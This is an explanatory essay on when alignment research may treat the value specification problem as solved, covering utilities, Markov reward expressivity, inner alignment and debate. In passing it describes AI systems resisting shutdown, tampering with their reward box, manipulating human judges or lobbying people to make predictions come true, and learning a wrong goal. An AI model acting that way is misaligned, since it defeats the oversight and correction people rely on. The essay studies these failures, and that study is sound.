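# When alignment research may assume that the value specification problem is solved

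## Research that takes the goal as given

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Part of the work is to state the goal in a form a machine can use, which researchers call the value specification problem. Once there is a goal, the remaining work is to train a system on it, plan toward it, keep the system open to correction, and choose well under uncertainty. A large share of alignment research covers only these later steps, on the assumption that the goal is right. This approach makes sense only if researchers can work out how a machine should pursue values before anyone has written the values down.

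### Utilities, rewards and policies

Suppose a household robot has to clear dinner plates from a table. It can carry all the plates to the sink in one stack, carry them in two trips, or leave them where they are. The single stack is quick but may fall.

A utility function gives a number to each outcome. Suppose the owner's utility function gives 10 to plates that reach the sink quickly, 8 to plates that reach it slowly, 2 to plates still on the table and 0 to broken plates. The robot cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

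EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. If the stack falls three times in ten, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Making two trips has a certain utility of 8, so the robot makes two trips. For a robot with a steadier arm, which drops the stack one time in ten, carrying the stack has an expected utility of 9, so it carries the stack. The goal is the same in both cases and only the probabilities differ.

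The numbers can come from the owner's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It takes a best and a worst outcome and finds the gamble between them that a person considers as good as some third outcome. If an owner is indifferent between slow clearing for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of quick clearing and a 20% chance of broken plates, slow clearing is four fifths of the way up the scale, at 8. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 doesn't change the robot's choices.

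Theorists disagree about whether utilities or preferences come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes one approach that starts from utilities and probabilities and works out what to prefer, and another that starts from preferences and treats the utility function as a summary of them. Research that assumes a correct goal for a machine usually takes the first approach.

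A reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour. For a robot carrying plates to the sink, it might give +1 for every plate that reaches the sink, −5 for every plate that breaks and −0.1 for every minute that passes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the robot tries actions, receives these numbers and adjusts its behaviour to raise their total over time. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "carry one stack if there are four plates or fewer, otherwise make two trips". A policy specifies what the robot does but not why, since two quite different reward functions can lead to the same policy.

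### Why the goal is hard to state

The owner cares about much more than plates, and none of the numbers above cover whether the robot sweeps the cat off the table or wakes the baby. The value specification problem is how to state what people want a machine to pursue in a form the machine can use. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes defining the desired behaviour from computing it. A definition counts as a solution if it determines in theory what the system should do, even if it requires infinite computing power or asking a person endless questions.

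Many researchers in the 2010s thought even this very difficult. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, with the task of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. More detailed goals had flaws too. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a machine to maximise the happiness that system recognised. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture enormous numbers of small animatronic dolls that look happy, a problem Hibbard later acknowledged.

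Soares explained the failure using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that optimising an objective that mentions only some of the variables often drives the rest to extreme values. Hibbard's goal counted happy-looking objects but did not specify their size or moral worth. Adding restrictions to the goal does little to fix this. If the designer requires real humans, the machine may drug them, and if the designer also forbids drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

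Soares also drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex (no short formula generates them) and fragile (leaving out one dimension, such as freedom, could destroy nearly everything of value). If that is right, writing the goal by hand is close to hopeless. Learning it from examples can also fail, which Soares illustrated with an old parable about a program that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, and the program had learned to measure brightness. A set of examples meant to teach human values could have a similar gap, because nobody would think to include a happy-looking doll labeled "worthless".

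### Four kinds of work that set the problem aside

Standard reinforcement learning begins with a known reward. A chess program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and researchers try to find a policy that collects the most reward. They do not ask whether winning is a good goal, and the mathematics is the same for any reward function the designer supplies.

Inner alignment research asks whether training on a good objective produces a system that pursues it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished this from outer alignment, the match between the training objective and what people want. Alex Turner has since criticised this division as turning one hard problem into two harder ones. The 2019 paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red.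 Reaching something red earns the same reward in those mazes, so the agent may learn that goal instead and, in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, competently go to a red object rather than a door.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, and it often uses unambiguous goals. The *diamond maximizer* problem asks for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on a finite computer too large to physically exist. Diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This definition leaves almost no room for argument about the goal, but the problem is still extremely hard.

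Decision theory takes utilities as inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normative decision theory covers only whether an agent's preferences and beliefs fit together, not which values the agent ought to have. Decision theorists dispute how an agent should combine its utilities with its probabilities, for instance when some outcome has infinite value or the agent dislikes risk.

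### The case for dividing the problem

One argument for taking the goal as given is division of labour. The essay *How to specify an alignment target* describes a common split between the technical problem of how to align a system to any target at all and the more political and philosophical question of what that target should be. AI companies now publish documents that describe the intended target, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Different people can draft such a document and design the training.

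Splitting a problem also reduces the number of options to search. Suppose there are 100 candidate training methods and 100 candidate goals. Searching them jointly means examining 10,000 pairs, while searching them separately means examining 200 candidates in total. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes this argument in general terms, on the condition that the subproblems are roughly independent. Whether they are depends on the problem, not on researchers' choices.

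The technical and moral parts of alignment may not be independent. The philosopher Iason Gabriel calls the belief that they are the "simple thesis" and disputes it, and *How to specify an alignment target* objects that some targets are more practical to implement than others. It gives the example of Anthropic's early work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Anthropic did not specify those words in detail. In practice, crowd workers' ratings and the models trained on them determined what the words meant, so the training method partly defined the goal.

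A stronger argument, at least for theoretical work, is that a simpler goal makes the mathematics tractable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, chose its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. It used computer chess as its example. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited computation could play it perfectly, and forty-six years later the program Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue never ran Shannon's full procedure, but it relied on the same concepts. The example is favourable to MIRI's argument because it was picked from the cases in which theory came first and proved useful. MIRI granted that engineers could get far without theory, as they since have, but it worried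 that they would not understand what they had built.

MIRI broke the diamond problem into three steps: model the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and rank the predictions. Researchers know how to do this by brute force when the program only has to maximize a score it receives. The program treats every possible hypothesis as a black box, keeps those that fit its observations, and picks the actions for which they predict the highest score. A program meant to make diamond receives no such score, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. If it then learns nuclear physics and switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, its label for "carbon atom" may no longer refer to anything. Researchers call this the ontology identification problem. The problem would be at least as serious for a machine with human values, but it is easier to see with a simple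 goal because disputes about values don't obscure it.

### What follows from a result about a perfect goal

Researchers also defend the assumption by arguing that a method that fails with a perfect goal will fail with an imperfect one. For example, if nobody can say how to build a machine that makes diamonds, nobody can say how to build one that makes the world better.

Taking the goal as given is mostly sound for negative results. In the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues, the reward was exactly what the designer intended, but it still did not determine whether the system would learn to seek doors or red things. A mistake in the reward would not normally fix that problem, and would add another. The exceptions include failures that arise because the goal is assumed to be perfect. A robot that is certain of its utility function may have no reason to let its owner switch it off, but one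 that treats the function as a guess might, so a proof that the first robot resists does not cover the second. Other failures depend on the task being extreme. A machine might fail to make as much diamond as physics allows but still manage to make a kilogram.

Positive results carry over much less well. Suppose the designer of the table-clearing robot forgets about breakage and writes a utility function that gives 10 to plates that reach the sink quickly, whole or broken. The robot with the unsteady arm now carries the single stack. This scores 7 on the owner's real utilities, slightly less than the 8 it could have had. An engineer then improves the planner, which finds a fourth action, tipping the table toward the sink. This is even faster and scores 12 on the written function, but it breaks every plate, so its real utility is 0.

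The extra option could never have made the robot's choice worse if its utility function had been correct. Because the function was flawed, a better planner increased the loss from 1 to 8. A theorem that the planner always finds the highest-scoring action would still be true, but it would not protect the owner from this loss.

Positive results often depend on other conditions as well. *What is ambitious value learning?* warns that learning a good utility function would not be enough for safety without unlimited computing power and data. A real system might act on the function before it had finished learning it, or meet situations in which what it had learned no longer applied. The brute-force method for earning a score, as MIRI described it, assumes that nothing can destroy the box that gives out the scores. If the machine can reach a breakable box, the highest-scoring plan is very likely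 to open it and fix the score at the maximum.

A positive result that takes the goal as given can still be useful, since it may show that a design is possible in principle and which piece is missing. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* acknowledged that reliable and error-tolerant designs do good only if the resulting agent pursues desirable outcomes. Taylor et al. (2016) accordingly included both research on specifying goals and research on systems that stay safe when the objective is somewhat wrong. The second kind of research does not need a perfect goal, and its positive results are easier to use.

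### Assuming a solution and asserting one

Assuming a solution for the sake of argument yields a conditional claim about what would follow if the goal were right. *What is ambitious value learning?* adopts its model of a utility-maximising machine "by fiat" to explore the consequences. Evidence about existing AI systems cannot refute such an assumption, only make the conclusion more or less interesting.

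Evidence bears on any claim that a solution exists or is near. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses one such claim. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to follow human directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well, and people asked whether MIRI's researchers should now think value alignment is easier than they had expected. The essay does not attribute to MIRI the view that AI systems would fail to understand human values. In 2015, Soares had already distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it, using the example that people know natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

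Part of the later dispute was about what "human values" means. It can mean what people say they value when asked, or what they would endorse after learning and reflecting far more than they have. A chatbot's good conduct is decent evidence that a machine can capture values in the everyday sense, but much weaker evidence that it can capture them in the idealised sense.

An assumption causes problems when later work treats it as established. For example, a paper proves that a design is safe if its reward function is correct, a summary omits that condition, and the next paper cites the design as safe. Stuart Armstrong's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that there is a general kind of alignment to which anyone could add the values afterwards.

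Researchers who take the goal as given should be able to state exactly what the assumption covers, whether a reward or utility function can represent the values, and how wrong the goal can be before the result fails. Those who study training must also show that a correct reward would produce an agent with the right goal, and that the agent could learn the goal before it acts. Research on shutdown, harm, manipulation, attitudes to risk, or choices that involve copies and predictors of the agent can take the goal as given only if its definitions and rules don't already depend on the values it left out.

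## Stating exactly what is assumed to be solved

Armstrong's objection starts with how loosely people state the assumption. In *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y*, Armstrong (2018) imagines worried researchers in 1933, just after the physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. The researchers ask whether people could build a bomb if they had "solved" chain reactions.

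The answer depends on what "solved" means. If it means that someone has detailed plans for a working bomb, with all the calculations, and that a rich industrial state could carry them out, the answer is trivially yes. It might instead mean only that some collection of matter can sustain a chain reaction, which leaves the researchers almost everything to work out. A more useful assumption, between these two, is that they know how much uranium-235 sustains a reaction. They would then have specific problems left to solve, like how to separate that much of it from natural uranium and how to bring it together fast enough.

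The essay came out of a conversation at an informal AI safety meeting. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wanted to test by experiment whether debate could produce aligned AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which is right. To get to the experiment, Krueger proposed assuming that the problem of defining human values was solved. The definition assumed in the conversation was based on what people would answer if they could think about specific questions for thousands of years.

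Armstrong pointed out that an AI could trick or coerce people into giving the answers it wanted, so the definition depends on the conditions under which people think. A definition that covers those conditions already contains much of what a safe debate needs, but without them debate researchers still have to work out what counts as trickery, so the assumption hasn't helped. In the extreme case, the definition is code that resolves every contradiction in what people want, and the only question left is whether the AI can run it.

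### Defining values and approximating them

Krueger explained in a comment on the essay that he was interested in "super-human feedback". His *My use of the phrase super human feedback* applies the term to debate and the related methods of amplification and recursive reward modelling. All three aim to give an AI better feedback about a person's intentions than that person could give unaided. The theory behind debate assumes a trusted way of making decisions, such as one person who can think about a question for as long as they like. The methods are meant to reach the same decisions much faster, perhaps in seconds instead of billions of years.

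Krueger separated an idealised process that defines what we want from a means of approximating it. He asked whether debate safely approximates a person's endless deliberation, assuming that such deliberation is a good definition of what the person wants.

This answers part of the objection well. Someone who thinks endless deliberation is a poor definition of values can still accept a finding about how closely debate matches it. But the finding depends on what counts as deliberation, for instance whether the person may talk to an AI that prefers one of the answers. Armstrong replied that definition and approximation could not yet be fully separated. Krueger thought it reasonable to assume that manipulation can be defined in principle. Armstrong doubted this in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, because an honest explanation also simplifies and selects information.

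Another commenter, unnamed on the discussion page, argued that approximation can fail even when the definition is clear. Suppose a person's brain contains a secret number and a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without running it. The person cannot inspect either, but can give the function an input. The function then scrambles that input together with the secret number. Half of the result replaces the secret number, and the person reads out the other half.

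With unlimited time, the person could work out the output after a million rounds by going through them all. A team of AI helpers couldn't speed this up, because each round depends on the secret number from the round before, and no amount of training would teach a machine to imitate the function. The commenter suggested that philosophical reflection might be like this, with hidden information in the brain that changes as the person thinks.

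Krueger replied that the human controls these methods and can ignore the AI advisers, so the result should be at least as good as the same person working alone for the same time. He accepted that when time is limited, the methods might fall short of unlimited deliberation, since they have to split up the work and some problems may not split well. The commenter thought the argument held even with unlimited time, but Krueger seems right about that case, because the person could do all the rounds. That doesn't help debate much, though, since debate is meant to avoid the wait. The example proves that a well-defined process can be impossible to shortcut. It is an open question whether moral reflection is such a process, and a hash function is an extreme comparison because cryptographers design it to have no pattern.

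### Five assumptions of increasing strength

Armstrong suggested two ways to make the assumption precise. One is to assume that we have an algorithm that would take a decade to compute what people would decide after a thousand years of debate. Researchers can then study whether a faster program could approximate its output and, separately, whether that output is a good definition of human values. The other is to assume only a few properties that any reasonable definition would have, such as implying that the extinction of all intelligent beings is bad.

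These suggestions fit into a longer series. Let V be a function that gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question about what people want. A researcher could assume any of the following, where each assumption includes the ones above it:

1. V exists.
2. We know some of its properties.
3. We can get its answer to any question, at a cost.
4. We can compute it cheaply on familiar questions.
5. We have code that computes it correctly and cheaply on every question.

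Armstrong's algorithm, which takes ten years per answer, would satisfy the third assumption only if people's decision after a thousand years of debate is the right answer. Without that extra claim, the algorithm is a precise target that may or may not be V.

A rough assumption is probably fine for exploring an idea, but a published result needs an exact one. One commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that precision matters most when people communicate, because a listener will often fill in a vague assumption differently from the speaker. In the commenter's view, someone thinking alone usually has a fairly detailed idea of what they mean, and making it rigorous too early can waste time. Armstrong replied that this varies from person to person, and that he had sometimes misled himself by assuming human values "solved" in his own head.

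### What each assumption leaves to study

Suppose an AI writes a plan to reorganise a city's hospitals. Two other AI systems debate whether the city should accept it, and a human judge decides. Does debate produce the right answer?

If we assume only that V exists, the question has a true answer but we have almost no way to find it. We can run the debate twice, with the two systems swapping sides the second time. If the judge accepts the plan once and rejects it once, one of the verdicts is wrong, but if the verdicts agree, both may still be wrong.

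Knowing some properties of V gives a one-sided test. If the judge approves a plan that would kill every patient, debate has failed. If the judge approves only plans that keep patients alive, that is weak evidence of success, since such a plan could still close the only maternity ward for no good reason. Armstrong also suggested a less extreme property, that telling people informative truths is compatible with their values, and an experimenter can check whether the debaters tell such truths.

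Much of the theory of debate makes the third assumption, that we can get V's answers but each one takes effort. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 for any question. The debaters and the judge can all consult the oracle, and the aim is to settle hard problems while consulting it only a few times. For the hospital plan, the oracle might be a panel of residents who think about each question for a month.

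*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a different quantity, the number of times the judge has to consult the debate transcript. Earlier work had shown that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE with the help of debaters of unlimited ability. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The new paper also proves that if the answer depends on all *n* pieces of input, the number of consultations must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. This lower limit grows very slowly, since doubling the input adds only a fixed amount to it.

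A researcher who assumes an oracle still has to say what happens when it makes mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does this unusually clearly. Debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which the paper says may be unrealistic. The paper replaces them with a single system that has to prove its answer to a weaker checker. The guarantees hold if the final answer stays the same even when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, or if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a function so regular that its values at some points determine its values elsewhere, as two points determine a straight line. The first condition might hold for a hospital plan if the decision rests on thousands of small judgments, but not if it rests on one judgment about whose lives to put first. There is no obvious reason to expect people's moral judgments to meet the second condition.

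The oracle model also leaves out manipulation, the problem that worried Armstrong. An oracle answers a question the same way regardless of who asks or what they said before, but a panel of residents can be flattered, frightened or misled. Krueger acknowledged that the theory ignores this. A theorem about an oracle therefore doesn't show whether a debater could corrupt the people the oracle represents.

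The fourth assumption, that V is easy to compute on familiar questions, lets researchers run experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper reports that debate helped the judge. It also states that the experiments tested only a narrower prerequisite for the full argument that debate is safe: whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in domains where people can verify the answer.

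Experiments like this leave open whether success on familiar questions carries over to unfamiliar ones. In his comment on Armstrong's essay, Krueger argued that we can train an AI on questions that people settle quickly, but can then only hope that it generalises to questions that would take them billions of years. He imagined two copies of himself making the same decision, one with AI helpers and one without. If they disagree, the helped copy may be better informed or may have been misled. Krueger was inclined to trust the copy without helpers. Another commenter added that no test of a black box can rule out a class of questions on which the approximation fails, because the test may not include any of them.

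*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is relevant to a small part of this problem. It compared judges' answers before and after a debate to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a difference that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is not statistical evidence of a real effect. Even a clear result would have shown only that the benefit carries over from one set of questions with known answers to a closely related set.

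If we have code for V that is right everywhere, we don't need debate to find out what people want, because the city can run the code on a description of its future hospitals. Debate might still help establish whether the description is accurate, for example whether the plan would shorten waiting times. Armstrong's remark that only running code remains is about right as an answer to Krueger's question about debate, but it slightly overstates the case for alignment as a whole, since a trained system might pursue something else even when the code is correct.

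### Problems that a division leaves out

Even a precise division can leave a problem that belongs to neither part. Suppose one team defines the right decision on the hospitals as the residents' view after a month of undisturbed thought, and another team builds an AI to predict that view. The AI could make its predictions more accurate by lobbying the residents during the month. Neither team has to prevent this, because the first only has to write the definition, which already says "undisturbed", and the second only has to make the predictions accurate.

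Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, divided the problem differently in 2018, when he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. If an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the AI is still aligned in this sense. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Rohin Shah, another researcher, described this as a split between motivation and competence, and contrasted it with defining good behaviour and then optimising for it. He thought splitting the problem by motivation and competence had practical advantages, because people are well motivated toward each other all the time, even though nobody has written down a complete definition of what another person wants. He also thought a well-meaning system's incompetence would probably cause smaller problems than a slight error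 in a definition, which can lead to a very bad outcome when a powerful system optimises for it. Shah acknowledged that the split was imprecise and that researchers had not done much work with it.

Wei Dai, commenting on the same proposal, liked the split as a way to break up the problem but objected to treating motivation as the urgent part. Helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems both fall under competence, and Dai considered both crucial and urgent. He also worried that an AI that sincerely wants to help might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or persuade them with a wrong moral argument.

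Christiano conceded that using a definition to set research priorities implicitly is bad, and that he should not have called the excluded problems less urgent when he explained his definition. He still wanted to discuss and solve those problems separately. Shah agreed that defending values against manipulation might be hard, since it probably takes a very competent AI, but thought the problem was further away. Dai replied that people need to work on it now even if it is further away, partly to find out in time whether it is too hard and the world needs another strategy, such as delaying advanced AI.

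Dai has the better argument about priorities. The usual reason to worry less about a well-motivated AI's mistakes is that people will notice them and ask for something else. An operator who gets apples instead of oranges, for example, can complain, and the AI will correct the mistake. But an operator whose values have been changed by a bad argument may be perfectly satisfied and not notice that anything went wrong.

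The boundary between the two parts is also unclear. A critic of Christiano's definition gave the example of a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about behaviour are bad, it may infer a completely wrong goal. It is hard to say whether such a system is trying to do what people want and failing, or pursuing something unrelated, so two teams working on different parts could each reasonably expect the other to fix the error.

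### A form of words

A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by stating what the assumed function covers, how anyone gets its answers, whether the system can influence them, and what remains unsolved. For an experiment on the hospital plan, the statement might be:

> We assume that a panel of residents gives the right answer to any yes-or-no question about the city's hospitals after a month of private deliberation. We can ask the panel at most 50 questions. The AI systems cannot contact the panel or affect what it reads. We do not assume that anyone can predict the panel's answers to other questions, and we test whether debate can predict them. We do not study how to protect the panel from influence outside the experiment.

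## Can a reward or utility function hold the values?

Most research that takes the goal as given assumes that a reward or utility function can represent people's values. This is a stronger assumption than that a panel can answer yes-or-no questions. If the values do not fit that form, no correct function exists, and a theorem that assumes a correct reward function does not apply to them.

### The simple thesis

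In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts the "simple thesis" that once researchers have solved the technical problem, they can "load" whatever values people choose. Some who hold this thesis also conclude that the philosophical questions can wait.

Gabriel's doubts come from reinforcement learning, where a system that maximises total reward has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness overall. Other moral theories fit less easily. Some require only that people have enough of certain goods. Theories of rights forbid doing certain things to a person even when others would gain more than that person loses. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test its reasons before acting.

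Part of the idea of "enough" is easy to write down. If five meals a week are enough, a utility function can give 1 to five or more meals and 0 to fewer. But an agent that maximises this function will still go to great lengths to raise the chance of five meals from 99% to 99.9%, because the function doesn't capture the willingness to stop trying.

Gabriel concluded only that the methods researchers use may influence which values they can encode. Later mathematical work made this more definite.

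### A goal that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function so that a learning agent, Bob, will do it. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. Alice could state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the possible sequences of events. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

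A smaller case shows why. A delivery robot in a hospital passes through two corridors, A and B. In each it can keep left (L) or right (R), and its choice does not affect which corridor comes next. The staff don't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side in both. There are four policies, LL, RR, LR and RL, where the first letter is the choice in corridor A. The staff want LL and RR to score higher than LR and RL.

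Let r(A, L) be the reward for keeping left in corridor A, and so on. Let w_A and w_B be the weights of the robot's visits to each corridor, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts the future. These weights are the same for every policy, because the robot's choices don't change where it goes. The values of the policies are:

V(LL) = w_A r(A, L) + w_B r(B, L)
V(RR) = w_A r(A, R) + w_B r(B, R)
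V(LR) = w_A r(A, L) + w_B r(B, R)
V(RL) = w_A r(A, R) + w_B r(B, L)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If both uniform policies scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible for any choice of rewards. For example, if keeping left earns 1, keeping right earns 0 and both weights are 1, LL scores 2 but RR scores 0, which is worse than either mixed policy.

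Abel and colleagues used the opposite goal, in which the agent must act differently in the two situations, and the same equation rules it out. Ordinary fairness includes goals like these. For example, an official may be free to be strict or lenient with two similar applicants but obliged to treat them alike. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a reward function could not express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

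The robot's designer can fix the problem by having the robot record which side it last used. The reward can then be 1 for using that side again, so LL and RR both earn the most reward. The equation no longer holds because the robot's choice now changes its next situation. But the designer has to know that consistency matters before deciding what the robot records. A team that settled the robot's description of the world before asking about values could find that it had already made one of those values impossible to reward.

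### When a single reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. Under their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories, the full records of what an agent observes and does, exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

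- **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
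- **Continuity.** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The corridor goal violates the last condition. Keeping left in B is better if the robot kept left in A, but keeping right in B is better if it kept right in A. The added step would have to reverse the order of the two histories, which no factor from 0 to 1 can do.

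A reward function can still represent preferences that meet only the first four conditions, but it may depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute this reward.

How restrictive these results are depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal under some Markov reward. The results therefore hardly restrict a task defined only by one best policy. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is the right test for most practical work. Their reason is that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect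 ones.

By this test, a single reward can replace several only if the goal is a fixed weighted sum of them. Suppose one plan gives 10 units of benefit to ward 1 and none to ward 2, another does the reverse, and a third gives each ward 5. Someone who cares most about the worse-off ward prefers the third plan. But any weighted sum gives the third plan the average of the other two plans' scores, so the third plan can never rank above both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward also can't express strict priorities or minimum thresholds, except in trivial cases, or the standard forms of risk aversion.

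Another of their examples is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point, which depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Any one environment has a reward that matches this instruction, but no single reward matches it in all environments. To write the reward, a designer would already have to know the environment well enough to list every place with no way back. The assumption that the reward function is correct may therefore hold in the laboratory but fail in another building, even though nobody's values have changed.

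### Turning a constraint into a number

Rights are harder to represent than trade-offs. A driverless taxi, for example, must not endanger pedestrians. The simplest way to represent this is to subtract, say, 1,000 points for endangering someone and add 1 point for every minute the taxi saves a passenger. The taxi will then endanger a pedestrian to save 1,001 minutes. With a larger penalty, it would have to save more minutes, but endangering a pedestrian would still not be prohibited.

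The designer could instead give safety strict priority and use time only to break ties. Since every journey carries some risk, the taxi would never leave the garage. Strict priority also violates the continuity condition, because no chance of harm, however small, makes a faster trip and a slower, perfectly safe one equally good.

A limit on average risk looks more reasonable. Suppose the taxi should be as quick as possible while keeping the expected risk at or below 2 in 1,000. It has three routes:

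| Route | Time | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 minutes | 3 in 1,000 |
| Slow | 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Very slow | 40 minutes | none |

The taxi prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the risk limit. Now suppose it must choose between two coin tosses, one between the slow and very slow routes and the other between the fast and very slow routes. The first takes 35 minutes on average, with a risk of 0.5 in 1,000. The second takes 30 minutes on average, with a risk of 1.5 in 1,000. Both are within the limit, so the taxi prefers the second, which is faster on average. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

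A defender of utility functions can fairly say that the fault in the taxi example lies in limiting only the average risk. When the coin toss sends the taxi down the fast route, a pedestrian in front of it is no safer for the chance that it could have gone the other way. A right protects each person on every journey, which a limit on the average does not do. This objection answers the example but doesn't provide a way to represent the right.

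The better option is usually to remove the forbidden actions and let the function rank what remains. Gabriel calls this approach, constrained optimisation, perhaps the most promising, but notes that designers must specify the constraints fully in advance and that existing methods tend to satisfy them only approximately. A researcher who uses it assumes that both the function and the list of forbidden actions are correct, and should say so.

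### The price of a richer input

Many of these problems disappear if a utility function scores whole histories. It can then give a high score to keeping a promise or treating two applicants alike. It can also give a low score to any history in which the machine itself kills someone, even if this prevents two killings by others. A function of this kind can represent almost any ranking, as long as the preferences are complete and consistent.

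This is a good reply to the claim that utility functions can only represent utilitarian values. But a researcher learns very little from a function that can represent anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, since the function can rate that history above all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which still maximises some utility function.

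The same freedom makes the function hard to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples more, or may have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both explanations fit the evidence, but only the first helps predict what the person will buy next week.

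Planning is also harder with an arbitrary function of histories, because it has no pattern that would let a planner reuse scores. If each step can go ten ways, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, far too many to score one by one. A Markov reward scores each kind of step once, so a robot that has learned the value of delivering medicine in one ward can use it in the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some utility functions are too hard even to compute, such as one that favours road networks with a short route through every town.

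Reward machines are one useful compromise. They add a small memory that records a few relevant facts about the past, much like the delivery robot's record of which side it last used, but someone still has to choose the facts. A researcher who defends the assumption by pointing out that utility functions over histories can represent any values cannot then rely on a training or planning method that works only for Markov rewards.

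### What the function is about

The easiest inputs to define are the machine's own sensor readings. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) observed that a goal defined on readings stays well defined however the machine's theory of the world changes, because the possible readings stay the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, avoids the problem by maximising the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world and the machine may manipulate the readings.

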